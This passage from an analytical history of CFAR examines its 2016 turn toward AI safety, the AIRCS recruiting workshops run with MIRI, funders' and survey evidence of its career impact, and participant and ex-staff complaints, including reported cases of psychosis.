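Many readers found the change hard to follow. One commenter on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* warned that its jargon would put off people CFAR wanted to attract. Zolayvar (2016) posted the change for discussion on Arbital, an online platform, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, and Salamon wished for a button to mark it as the wrong question. She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she hadn't worked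 out how to say this clearly. Presumably she meant that people who treat clear thinking only as a tool for a cause will do it badly, so even the cause needs people who value clear thinking for itself. That view is reasonable, but it leaves open what the staff should do when the two aims conflict.

### What people had wanted from cause neutrality

Part of the confusion came from the term "cause-neutrality". *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a working paper from the Centre for Effective Altruism, distinguishes four meanings, including cause-impartiality and cause-agnosticism. People are cause-impartial if they choose between causes by an unbiased estimate of how much good each would do, and cause-agnostic if they are unsure how the causes compare. An organisation that weighs the options fairly and settles on AI risk is impartial but no longer agnostic. Most of those who objected in 2016 wanted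 CFAR to stay agnostic, or at least to serve people whatever cause they supported.

They had different reasons. A participant from that year's May workshop had been willing to come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work the participant doubted. Several people who shared Salamon's concern about AI told her that neutrality would attract a wider range of participants, and that an open focus on AI might scare them off. The second argument is awkward because it treats a neutral image as a way to reach people who would otherwise stay away.

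A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 camps supported some seminars for AI researchers, but made a better argument against making them CFAR's whole mission. The lawyer argued that if the staff all believed AI risk mattered most and spent their time with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the ways of reasoning that led to that conclusion. They would also have no outside check, because a layperson can't tell whether AI risk has gone down, whereas anyone can look up the global temperature or count the nuclear warheads a campaign has secured. In the lawyer's view, going from two such seminars a quarter to four would gain little, and the staff would lose whatever they might have learned from other kinds of people.

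Someone replied that the number of seminars mattered less than people being able to make plans that depend on one another. They can do this when they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety, but not in a group that presents itself as neutral. That may well be true, but it makes the lawyer's worry worse, because people who have organised their plans around a shared belief will find that belief harder to give up.

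The lawyer expected to stop making a modest annual donation. Another donor had held back for years because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it promoted. That donor now refused to give "even 1 cent" but offered to support a truly neutral institute more generously. Others welcomed the change. One intended to keep donating, and another was relieved that CFAR would be open about its goals.

Salamon (2016) replied to these concerns on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. In a footnote she wrote that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", above all with Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation. She attributed most such failures to poor planning rather than scheming, and compared them to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not finishing it.

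The comparison is too gentle, because Smith and Galef had spent more than four years building an organisation whose purpose then changed, while Salamon had been recruiting for existential risk since the 2011 camp. She may have sincerely expected the two aims to fit together, but her colleagues needed to know early on which would take priority if they didn't. Galef stepped down as president at the end of that month. By then Salamon had announced that Galef would start a small spin-off to arrange double crux conversations. It would be housed at CFAR but, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, would "not have opinions on AI".

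Salamon also said that participants could still expect CFAR to try to give them all the information they would want, including facts that the staff thought misleading or likely to pull them towards the "wrong" conclusion. CFAR would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let them develop their own values and arguments. A reader compared CFAR to a social democrat who, when a libertarian asks her about government policy, tells him everything relevant she knows rather than only the evidence for her own side.

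Salamon's most demanding promise was that the staff would do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". Participants should be able to learn exactly why the staff were treating them in a certain way without making that treatment less effective. A good maths lesson passes this test, but a sales trick fails because it stops working on a customer who recognises it. The test is clear enough for outsiders to apply, but Salamon didn't say who would do so.

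She would not promise equal attention to every use of rationality, because CFAR was too small to pursue them all "without horrible dilution". One reader agreed that staff shouldn't pretend to have no views, but wanted CFAR as an organisation to take a position only where it had to.

### Programmes for AI students and researchers

CFAR had begun this work well before it changed its mission. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, recommended CFAR for one of its first AI safety grants. The grant was $111,757 for a specialised workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", or about $2,480 per student, when CFAR normally charged $3,900. According to a commenter on Salamon's second post, two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, had already attended CFAR workshops.

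That same month, from the 7th to the 26th, CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows programme. Rice and Naik couldn't establish whether this was the workshop the grant was for. The institute paid the money on 1 September, after the programme had ended, so it was probably for something else, though grants can cover past costs. The programme was much longer than a mainline workshop, and the staff openly intended it to lead some fellows to MIRI. Salamon later said that in both this programme and AIRCS, the series that followed, participants studied technical questions about AI, practised working out for themselves whether it was dangerous and how they might make a superhuman AI safe, and discussed how to keep the size of the stakes from overwhelming their good sense.

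Neither Salamon's 2016 posts nor her later account of CFAR's AI programmes lists CFAR's camps for secondary-school students among those programmes, though gifted teenagers might take up AI safety later. The organisers of SPARC, the American camp, advertised its first session in 2012 as a free summer camp on maths and rationality. ESPR, a European version, received its first large grant in 2017 and became a separate organisation in 2019.

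A former staff member recalled in 2021 that between 2015 and 2018 most of CFAR's effort did not go into finding people for MIRI. That changed with AIRCS. By the end of 2019, Salamon reported, about half of the staff's workshop days over the past year had gone into educating potential AI safety researchers. Mainline workshops, reunions and other alumni events had taken up about 30% of workshop days over two years. She kept them because the staff were spreading unusual mental techniques and needed thoughtful people from many backgrounds to tell them when an idea was terrible.

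### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR began running the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops together in February 2018. They held eight that year and many more in 2019. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours from Berkeley. The workshops were free, and the organisers paid for flights from anywhere in the world.

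MIRI looked for participants in communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem of AI safety. One was the functional programming community, which builds software out of mathematical functions. Shlegeris handled admissions and accepted technical people who weren't computer scientists. He also taught classes at the workshops, led discussions on AI risk, and did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs.

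Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop* (2020) is the most detailed account by a participant. Milchior had done postdoctoral research in logic and automata theory in France, and applied to MIRI in 2019 after seeing a post by Shlegeris urging software engineers to apply. He took an easy online programming quiz and had two hour-long calls with a researcher, in which he said he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. MIRI then paid him well for a two-day programming task and invited him to an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship.

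Arthur found about twenty participants. One was writing a doctorate on AI safety and another could quote the research from memory, while others had come out of curiosity. Small groups rotated through sessions of about seventy minutes, many of which covered CFAR's usual material, including the inner simulator, double crux and Focusing. Participants could practise these techniques on a question about AI or a problem of their own. They also did Circling, in small groups on the first two days and in one long session with everybody on the third. Someone asked why they were Circling when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI. Arthur decided to trust the staff and wait for the point to become clear, but it never quite became clear to him.

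In one of the sessions on AI, a speaker described a failed attempt to simulate the brain of a tiny worm. In another, Shlegeris multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire and compared the result with computing power. By this estimate, a supercomputer should already have been able to simulate a human being, and he asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. This fit Salamon's promise to teach people to reason instead of giving them conclusions. Salamon also had a group list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea.

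Arthur also asked staff why they put the chance of catastrophe within a century at 2% or more. One thought that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current systems from human-level AI. Soon after a class on double crux, Arthur realised that he disagreed with most of the staff because he was much more pessimistic about the future of research and doubted that companies would pay for decades of it without a return. Finding the source of a disagreement in this way is roughly what double crux is meant to do. But he went home still unsure why the staff thought the risk was so high or what he could do about it.

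Salamon described a slow process in which some people thought hard about AI risk for a few days, went back to their jobs or studies for some months while they absorbed it, and then came to another workshop. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who joined MIRI, attended eight to ten of the workshops. He used them to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with programmers like himself, so AIRCS also trained people to recruit others.

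The organisers were open about the connection with hiring. In the discussion below Arthur's post, Salamon wrote that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that!" She would also count it as a success if someone joined another AI safety organisation or discovered that the field didn't suit them. But MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers because it had posts to fill. After the pandemic, it no longer had the research programmes it had been hiring for, and Salamon gave that as the main reason the workshops didn't return.

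### Helping people while assessing them

When instructors asked participants to work on a personal problem, Arthur's was that he needed a job and had no salary. The instructor helping him with it might later be asked for an opinion of him. In Circling, he felt he had to be open about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for a post. At the end, he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop, which for him was part of a job interview, before he knew the result.

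He responded by holding things back. He thought the calculation about brains and computers made no sense, because complicated programs work only if somebody takes great trouble over them, but he kept the full objection to himself, partly because it wouldn't have helped his application. He wanted to ask why MIRI was hiring software developers at all, but didn't. He would have found the workshop easier if Shlegeris had told him he wouldn't get the internship, but he was afraid that asking would hurt his chances. The assessment made him uncomfortable and also kept the staff from hearing the honest disagreement they had asked for.

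During the workshop, a MIRI employee told Shlegeris to think of it as a place to meet people, not as an interview. Half a week later, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI had decided not to go ahead with him for now.

Replying to the post, Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had settled the matter and said he thought this was reasonable. He had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but thought he was a very good programmer and worth the risk. He objected to describing Circling as being "as honest as possible". He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. His main safeguard was to be as open and accurate with applicants as he could, which he thought was unusual among recruiters, and he believed he did warn them about the awkwardness. Salamon thanked Arthur for describing what had distressed him and said the staff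 kept making small adjustments in response to such comments.

Arthur acknowledged that he might have forgotten a warning. He would have liked to hear Shlegeris's guess about his chances before attending. He also believed that the staff had been honest with him and cared about the participants, and he was glad he had gone.

Neither man accused the other of deceit, and the staff's defence is convincing on disclosure, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. An applicant who knows that his instructor may influence the decision has more reason to choose a harmless problem and express a suitable feeling. Salamon's own test in 2016 was that the exercises should work just as well when participants understood what was going on, and for Arthur they worked worse. It's also not clear that the method was good for MIRI. Yudkowsky had warned in 2009 that people learn to game weak tests once a job depends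 on the result, and a person's manner in a circle of strangers is surely a weak test of whether he can do research.

MIRI had reasons for wanting to see people over several days. One commenter argued that a long visit lets both sides find out whether they enjoy thinking together, which a two-hour interview can't show. The same commenter thought that Arthur had minded the assessment more than most participants do, and that the problem was common at social events in the Bay Area, where guests often meet possible employers. Kmett enjoyed collaborating with MIRI, but his experience is weak evidence here because he got to work there. The organisers could have kept the long visit and reduced the conflict by excluding anyone with a say in hiring from the classes on personal problems. They had instead combined some of these roles, with Shlegeris choosing participants, teaching them and interviewing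 applicants.

Arthur at least knew that he was a candidate. The former staff member who described CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018 said that instructors at its regular programmes also looked out for people who might be useful to MIRI. Participants in those workshops had usually paid for help with their own lives, and some had chosen CFAR because they thought it was independent. In the 2025 discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Sabien wrote that certain staff members had pursued agendas that they often didn't reveal. Shlegeris's defence of AIRCS, that applicants knew where they stood, covers these participants only if someone had told them about the scouting. Even so, the scouting might do a participant no harm, and a good job offer might be very welcome.

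## What funders' reviews and career records show

By January 2017 most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop. That doesn't show that the workshops recruited them, because people who already hoped to work at MIRI had good reasons to attend.

Suppose MIRI hires ten people who have been to a workshop. Without the workshop, six would have joined at the same time, two would have joined a year later, and two would have stayed in their old careers. The workshop has then brought MIRI two researchers and two extra years of work. Even this may overstate the benefit. If MIRI had other good candidates for those two researchers' posts, it gained only the difference between the people it hired and the next best. And if either of them gave up useful safety work elsewhere, the field lost that work.

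Any estimate of how a career would have gone without the workshop (the counterfactual) is partly guesswork, and most of these estimates come from the alumni themselves.

### MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital

CFAR (2017) published case studies in January, a month after Salamon announced its new focus on AI safety. The staff chose alumni whose work mattered for existential risk and asked them how their lives would have gone without CFAR. Cases chosen this way can show how a workshop might change a career, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

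Five of them concern researchers at MIRI.

| Researcher | CFAR event | Situation beforehand | What might have happened without CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Workshop, 2013 | Already collaborating with MIRI, but reluctant to join | No estimate |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop, 2012 | Choosing between academia and data science | 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop, 2015 | Planning to do machine learning research at Google | 10% to 50% chance of never joining; otherwise a delay |
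| Scott Garrabrant | Summer Fellows, 2015 | Choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral post | Most likely joining half a year later |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Summer Fellows, 2015 | Interested, but expecting to need several more years of study | No estimate |

We can make a rough sum from what three of the five said. If CFAR doubled LaVictoire's chance of joining, half of the people in his position who joined would have done so anyway, so he counts as half an extra researcher. Taylor counts as 0.3 if we take the middle of her range. Garrabrant gave no percentage, but 0.2 seems fair for someone who thought he would most likely have joined anyway. Together they come to about one extra researcher, plus the time gained because people started sooner.

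One researcher could still matter a great deal to an organisation with six research fellows. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said that MIRI was so short of talent from 2013 to 2016 that if one of its researchers hadn't joined, it probably wouldn't have hired someone else instead. He considered Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, MIRI's most important result in five years. Soares also credited Fallenstein with bringing him to MIRI at least a couple of years early. She couldn't say why leaving her doctoral programme felt so wrong. After her workshop, she worked out the reasons with a CFAR staff member, partly by goal factoring, and found that she could resolve them.

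Soares guessed that what his staff had learned from CFAR accounted for 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output. Taylor put the gain in her own productivity at 15% to 20%. These figures are much weaker evidence than the career changes, since nobody measured research output, and people are poor judges of why they work well. MIRI (2017) also called the workshops "a big assist to our work" in its February newsletter.

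CFAR's influence on the Future of Life Institute was more indirect. Four of the institute's five founders had attended CFAR's workshops or the 2011 camps that preceded them, and one of them, Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's birth. The workshops had enlivened a group of rationalists in Boston, some of whom set up a shared house called Citadel in 2013. Victoria Krakovna, who had been to a 2011 camp, lived there and met Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn when they visited. Many of the volunteers for the institute's first conference on AI safety, in January 2015, came from the Boston group. The conference led to a $10 million research grant from Elon Musk.

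Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, and the conference might not have happened. She also thought some of the founders would most likely have started a different project to reduce existential risk. Tegmark, Tallinn and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already organised a conference together in 2011. So CFAR probably helped the institute start sooner or in a stronger form, mainly by bringing people together.

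Arbital, an online discussion platform, had a team of four, all CFAR alumni. Stephanie Zolayvar had been a software engineer at Google in Seattle and gave part of her salary to charity. She thought that without CFAR she would still be doing something similar, though another event might have changed her mind. She credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her progress towards being able to do whatever work she thought important, and the surrounding community with the rest. Her colleague Alexei Andreev thought he might have taken every step towards Arbital without CFAR, but later. Both accounts concern how people came to Arbital. CFAR's case for the platform itself depended on a small startup's "potential" to improve public discussion, which was uncertain.

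People in these accounts often thought they would have taken a similar path without CFAR, but later. Stefan Schubert, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought he might have followed much the same path one or two years later. Peter McIntyre, who left medical school and joined the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought he would more likely than not have finished his degree and perhaps joined a similar organisation two years later. An earlier start matters a lot if dangerous AI is coming soon, but it is a smaller achievement than producing a researcher who would otherwise never have worked on the problem.

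### The count of 159 alumni

CFAR also tried to count the people it had helped do more good in the world. It surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and June 2017, and staff read each answer to judge whether the person was doing high-impact work, whether this was substantially better than their old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant part. According to CFAR's impact report (2017), 159 of 894 alumni, or 18%, met all three conditions.

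| Main activity | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist causes | 32 |
| Preparing for technical AI safety work, with no job or record in it yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work, done or planned | 27 |
| Working with effective altruist or AI organisations | 19 |
| Leading or helping local groups and events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its school camps | 13 |
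| Other | 8 |

The total includes very different achievements. A person could qualify by giving $5,000 to effective charities or by planning to give 5% of their income. Only 34 people, about 4% of all alumni, appear in the two categories for MIRI and other effective altruist or AI organisations. Another 28 had taken steps towards a job in AI safety, and CFAR counted them based on what it expected them to do.

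The count could also be too low. About half of the alumni never answered, and about a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, so CFAR counted them as showing no increase. But people whose lives CFAR had changed were probably more likely to answer, so those who didn't answer may have benefited less often.

In July 2017, CFAR's staff asked 29 of their highest-impact alumni for interviews. They asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a good way to reduce the effect of politeness, because people who want to sound impressive will say they would have done well without CFAR too. The staff also asked about other influences and let each person check the resulting profile for accuracy.

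Two of the 29 didn't reply or didn't want a profile. CFAR seemed to have made little difference for five of the remaining 27, even though the staff had picked people they thought it might plausibly have helped. The staff judged that 13 of the other 22 had increased their expected impact by at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation would add. The profiles are private, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

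All twelve of the profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Most of the 22 profiled alumni had struck the staff as especially promising when they arrived. CFAR had mostly helped these alumni decide what to do about a problem they already cared about, and had rarely persuaded newcomers that AI was dangerous.

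CFAR scored each person's increase in impact from 0.1 to 10, and found that its AI-focused programmes produced about 3.3 times as much per participant as its mainline workshops. Salamon could reasonably cite this in favour of her change of mission. But the AI programmes attracted people who were already on their way into the field, and who would have scored higher even if both kinds of programme had helped equally. CFAR warns more generally in its report that the things that predict an increase don't necessarily cause it.

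### The funders' judgements

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, became CFAR's biggest funder in these years. Its first general grant, in 2016, provided $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 for a European summer camp. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected. It thought CFAR had improved only a little in two years, "with the possible exception" of running the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows programme.

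Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because CFAR seemed to be drawing talented people into work on AI risk, and because better funding might help CFAR improve its management. Most of the grant was for basic needs such as higher salaries, an operations employee and outside accountants. Open Philanthropy was more interested in whether the workshops brought people into effective altruism than in whether the techniques worked.

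Open Philanthropy cited three examples of CFAR's past success: the founding of the Future of Life Institute, the fellows programme, and Wave, a company that made it cheaper to send money abroad and whose founder considered CFAR influential in its success. The first example relied on conversations with CFAR and comments by Tegmark. The grant is therefore weaker confirmation of CFAR's case studies than it may seem, since both drew on much the same account from the same people.

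The second example was more specific. Open Philanthropy understood that the fellows programme had been relatively successful at recruiting for MIRI, but it wasn't sure how valuable those recruits were. Their value depended partly on whether MIRI was doing the right research. When Open Philanthropy chose to fund CFAR, it guessed that the recruits might be quite valuable, but it lowered that estimate substantially after finishing a review of MIRI's research.

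Even on that question, Open Philanthropy's view changed. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It later raised its support to $3,750,000 over three years, according to its page on the renewal. Another of its MIRI grants, for $2,652,500, covered a summer fellows programme and workshops for computer scientists, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. So Open Philanthropy funded this kind of recruitment through MIRI as well as through CFAR.

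Open Philanthropy had also asked CFAR to publish figures on how alumni had changed their plans, and the case studies and the impact report helped to meet that request. They were useful evidence, but CFAR produced them while it hoped for a renewal. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018, with $1,000,000 over two years. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* reports that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. Open Philanthropy would next judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes improved people's careers.

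Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* dates the last general grant to CFAR, of $375,000, to February 2020. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, and gave no reason for leaving. CFAR may have failed the test set in 2018, or the funder's priorities or staff may have changed. Open Philanthropy funded CFAR again in 2022, with $700,000 for its American summer camp.

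The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from effective altruists' donations, was still backing CFAR in April 2019, when it included an unrestricted $150,000 for CFAR in its grant round. In its write-up *August 2019* (2019), the fund recommended the same amount again, to help promising people reason better and find high-impact work, but it did not end up paying it. The member keenest on each grant wrote the explanation, so the fund's write-ups are closer to arguments in favour than to independent reviews.

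According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CFAR more than $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000. Several informed donors thought its work worth supporting, but they often relied on the same alumni stories and belonged to the same circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected donors.

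### The 2020 survey of influences

Open Philanthropy collected better evidence between September and November 2020, too late to have affected its exit grant. It surveyed people who worked, or hoped to work, on problems that could shape the very long-term future, such as AI risk and engineered pandemics. Before showing them any list of organisations, it asked what had most increased the good they could expect to do. This allows for other explanations better than a survey by CFAR does, because respondents could as easily name a parent, a book or a university friend.

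Most of the 217 respondents named four factors each, for a total of 867. Fewer than 16 respondents, or under 8%, named CFAR, and these mentions made up less than 2% of all answers. Open Philanthropy reports that CFAR still ranked fourth among the specific people, organisations, writings and discussion groups named, because the answers were so varied. When someone named AIRCS or the summer fellows programme, the analysts split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

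The survey also asked about 34 possible influences by name. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose combines all the measures and puts CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. The first tier includes Yudkowsky's writings, 80,000 Hours and local effective altruist groups. So the essays that CFAR's instructors relied on seem to have influenced these people more consistently than the workshops did. But the ranking doesn't account for cost or size, and for an organisation that taught a few hundred people a year, having anywhere near the influence of a popular author might be a good result.

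The choice of respondents probably favoured CFAR. The survey was by invitation only, and Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite with advisers from its own network, some of whom worked at organisations in the survey. Someone whom CFAR had introduced to that network was more likely to be invited than an equally good researcher who had never met anyone in it. The response rate was excellent, at 217 out of 242, but that doesn't correct for bias in who was invited. Most of the influences dated from about 2015 to 2018, so the survey probably missed some of CFAR's early successes and much of what AIRCS did in 2019.

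Some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. The analysts checked fifty in detail, and about a fifth of those named one organisation, text or group as a top influence in the open question, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list.

More seriously, the survey covered only people who had stayed, so it would have missed anyone who had considered working on AI risk but was put off the subject by a workshop. Rose found that respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for groups and writings associated with rationalism than for others. There were exceptions, which the published results don't identify, so CFAR may have been one.

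### An alumnus who went into AI capabilities

A workshop can also change someone's career in a way that makes the problem worse. In the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, one alumnus recalls enjoying CFAR about ten years earlier. It finally got them to act, and they began studying how to contribute to AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. The alumnus now thinks this was a bad result and doubts whether anything they have done since makes up for it.

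The alumnus suspects that this is the usual result of making people more effective, because the researchers who gain most may be those who worry least about the danger. One career can't establish that, but it is plausible. Trigger-action plans and resolve cycles work equally well for someone making AI safer and someone making it more powerful. CFAR's defenders could answer that its workshops also taught people to think about consequences. The alumnus had considered that and still saw no obvious way to prevent the problem.

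CFAR's count was poorly suited to finding such cases. CFAR surveyed alumni about whether their positive impact had grown, and interviewed only those who seemed to be doing especially well. It admits that this method would tend to miss people who had given up better work under its influence. It also listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the organisations where alumni were doing good. Both employ safety researchers, including Krakovna at DeepMind, but both build the powerful systems that CFAR's founders feared. Whether a job there counts as doing good depends on what the person does, and on whether one thinks safety research inside such a company makes up for helping it compete.

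### Other routes into AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Newcomers to AI safety no longer depend on a few workshops and personal introductions. MATS, a research training programme, brings people to Berkeley for two or three months of full-time work under an established researcher. Others first take an intensive technical course or study on a grant. deco writes in *deco's quick takes* that two such courses, ARBOx and ARENA, helped with a move into AI safety over one summer.

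These programmes resemble the three-week Summer Fellows course of 2015 more than a mainline workshop, because participants spend most of their time on technical work. It's unclear whether CFAR influenced them, since universities have long run summer schools and paired students with supervisors, and the organisers could easily have arrived at the format without CFAR. A programme like MATS also avoids some of the trouble Arthur Milchior had at AIRCS, because a mentor can judge participants by months of research instead of by how they talk about their feelings over four days.

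## What participants and former staff report, and how complaints were handled

Surveys by CFAR and Open Philanthropy mostly reached people who had stayed in touch. People who went home hurt or disappointed are more likely to appear in blog posts or comment threads. Such accounts can show that something happened to someone, often in more detail than a survey, but not how common it was, because people choose whether to write and those with nothing striking to report usually don't.

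### Accounts from satisfied participants

Ben Kuhn, who ran Harvard's effective altruism group as a student, attended the May 2013 workshop and reviewed it a little over a year later. He reported that he used to forget appointments and leave important tasks until too late, but hardly ever did by the time of the review. His earlier attempts to get organised had failed. After the workshop, he experimented until he had a set of software tools and daily and weekly reviews that worked.

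He also left his choir. He liked singing with other people, and he could do that at occasional singing parties without rehearsing the same piece over and over. This reasoning was effectively goal factoring, though he didn't call it that. He noticed that a starchy dinner after a short night ruined his concentration for an hour or two, and that staying up late lost him more time the next day than it gained, so he began to insist on eight and a half hours of sleep. Through the alumni network he found a job and several speakers for his group.

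Kuhn rarely used some of the techniques as CFAR had taught them, though he thought he had absorbed the principles. He found the lessons on Bayes's theorem fairly unhelpful and doubted that he reasoned much better than before. Participants in CFAR's 2015 study showed a similar pattern. They clearly improved in how they handled projects, but CFAR could not detect any improvement in their reasoning. Kuhn warned that some of the changes he saw in himself might have happened anyway, or if he had flown to California just to spend time with similar people.

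Other participants described their experiences in the 2025 discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. One, who later became a volunteer mentor and then an employee, said they had gained the confidence to keep working on personal problems and, as an employee, had learned to be on time. Another went to a free workshop in Prague in 2022 and liked the people, the teachers and the time set aside for problems everyone had been putting off. But the techniques seemed to this participant much like a time-management course with some group coaching. The same participant suspected that high expectations, the fee and the atmosphere of commitment made some people productive and might be unhealthy for others.

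### Sabien's warning and Salamon's reply

The most serious warning in that discussion came from Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook and worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019. He said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He was worried about some of the people running them, who he said had repeatedly caused harm, but he made no confident prediction about the classes themselves. In June 2022 he had emailed one of these people to say that they should leave any such project to others, and he got no answer.

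Sabien thinks a workshop makes people vulnerable even when nobody means them harm. They spend days away from home, discussing their problems and values with strangers, and the instructors have higher status than they do. He had assumed that all his colleagues felt the kind of duty to participants that doctors and therapists have to their patients, but he came to believe that some colleagues might put their own agendas ahead of a participant's interests.

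Sabien saw no such problem for "95+%" of participants, though this was his impression rather than a count. If CFAR taught about two thousand people, the rest could number as many as a hundred. He described no individual case. One reader urged him to give details, since others might consider some of the conduct harmless and CFAR could not respond to unspecified accusations. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could, given constraints he wished he didn't have. He was a well-placed colleague, but readers can't check whether he was right to lose trust in some of the staff.

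He also argued, correctly, that happy alumni can't refute him, because people who were treated well may never have seen anyone treated badly. If 5% of participants had a bad experience, an applicant who asked ten alumni chosen at random would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of hearing only good reports. But she would also hear only good reports if nobody had been mistreated.

Salamon denied the central charge. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care, and that she generally told participants about her recruiting for AI safety when it was relevant to her dealings with them. When someone pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't, although others trust them more, she agreed that disclosure doesn't make a person neutral. A former colleague who had worked on the AIRCS workshops recalled that it could feel callous to have deep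 personal conversations with someone for days and then quickly decide in a staff meeting not to take them further. The colleague knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or mistreated.

Salamon conceded other kinds of harm. She suspects that a number of participants suffered damage to their skills, outlook and tastes that neither they nor the staff could easily notice. She also said she had harmed people, most of them not mainline participants, by trying to talk to parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure. Some of these people were so anxious to matter to AI safety that they clung to painful jobs at places like CFAR and MIRI, believing that their lives would otherwise be worthless. She still thinks the workshops were probably good for people overall, especially those who came briefly and kept other influences in their lives.

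Another commenter, Tsvi, wrote that earlier CFAR activities had often been very helpful but had also fairly often damaged people's judgement. Tsvi thought this happened because CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, did not treat newcomers as people who could help decide what the group believed, so newcomers deferred to those who had been there longer.

If ten people estimate when a dangerous AI will arrive, and their errors are independent and about the same size, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about a third as much as one person's (1/√10). If nine of them adopt the leader's estimate, the average is no better than the leader's guess, but it looks as if ten people reached it independently. Salamon accepted that CFAR had this problem. She said it was more or less why the workshops took five years to return, and it is close to her theory of what went wrong.

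### Mania and psychosis

Adele, also commenting on the 2025 announcement, thought rationalists were strangely incurious about why their activities seemed to trigger psychosis. People in a psychotic state can't tell what is real, so a good course in telling what is real should, if anything, protect against psychosis.

Salamon answered that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full-blown episodes of mania or psychosis at an event or shortly afterwards. The first was in CFAR's early years. The second, in about 2018, seemed to start when a participant, during comfort zone exploration, tried cannabis that another participant had supplied without the staff's knowledge. The first person had had a milder episode before, and the second may have too. For comparison, Salamon knew of one episode among people who had been accepted and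 committed to coming but hadn't yet attended.

Two cases in 1,800 is a rate of about 1.1 per 1,000. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 per 1,000, even if Salamon heard about every episode. She may well have missed some, since someone who falls ill two weeks after getting home has no particular reason to tell CFAR.

"Shortly after" is also vague, and the length of time she meant matters. If one in a thousand people like CFAR's participants would have such an episode each year even without a workshop, you would expect about 1.8 episodes among 1,800 people in a year but only 0.07 in a fortnight. Two cases would therefore be unremarkable over a year but alarming over a fortnight. The assumed rate may be too low, because CFAR's participants were mostly young adults, and Salamon has heard that psychosis is more common among autistic people, who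 seem to be common in the rationalist community.

Her comparison group could help with this, but she didn't say how many people were in it or how long they waited. Nearly everyone who attended must first have waited as an accepted applicant, so the comparison group may have been as large as the group of participants. If people typically waited two months, one episode in the comparison group would suggest a lower rate than two episodes in the two weeks around a workshop. But one more episode in the comparison group would make the totals equal, and she could have missed one because people who cancel don't always say why.

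The figures suggest that full-blown episodes soon after a workshop were rare, unless CFAR missed most of them, but can't show whether the workshops raised the risk. Salamon added that people who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops tell her about similar cases. Adele accepted that CFAR might not be unusually bad, but still thought the wider community had far too many such cases.

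### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

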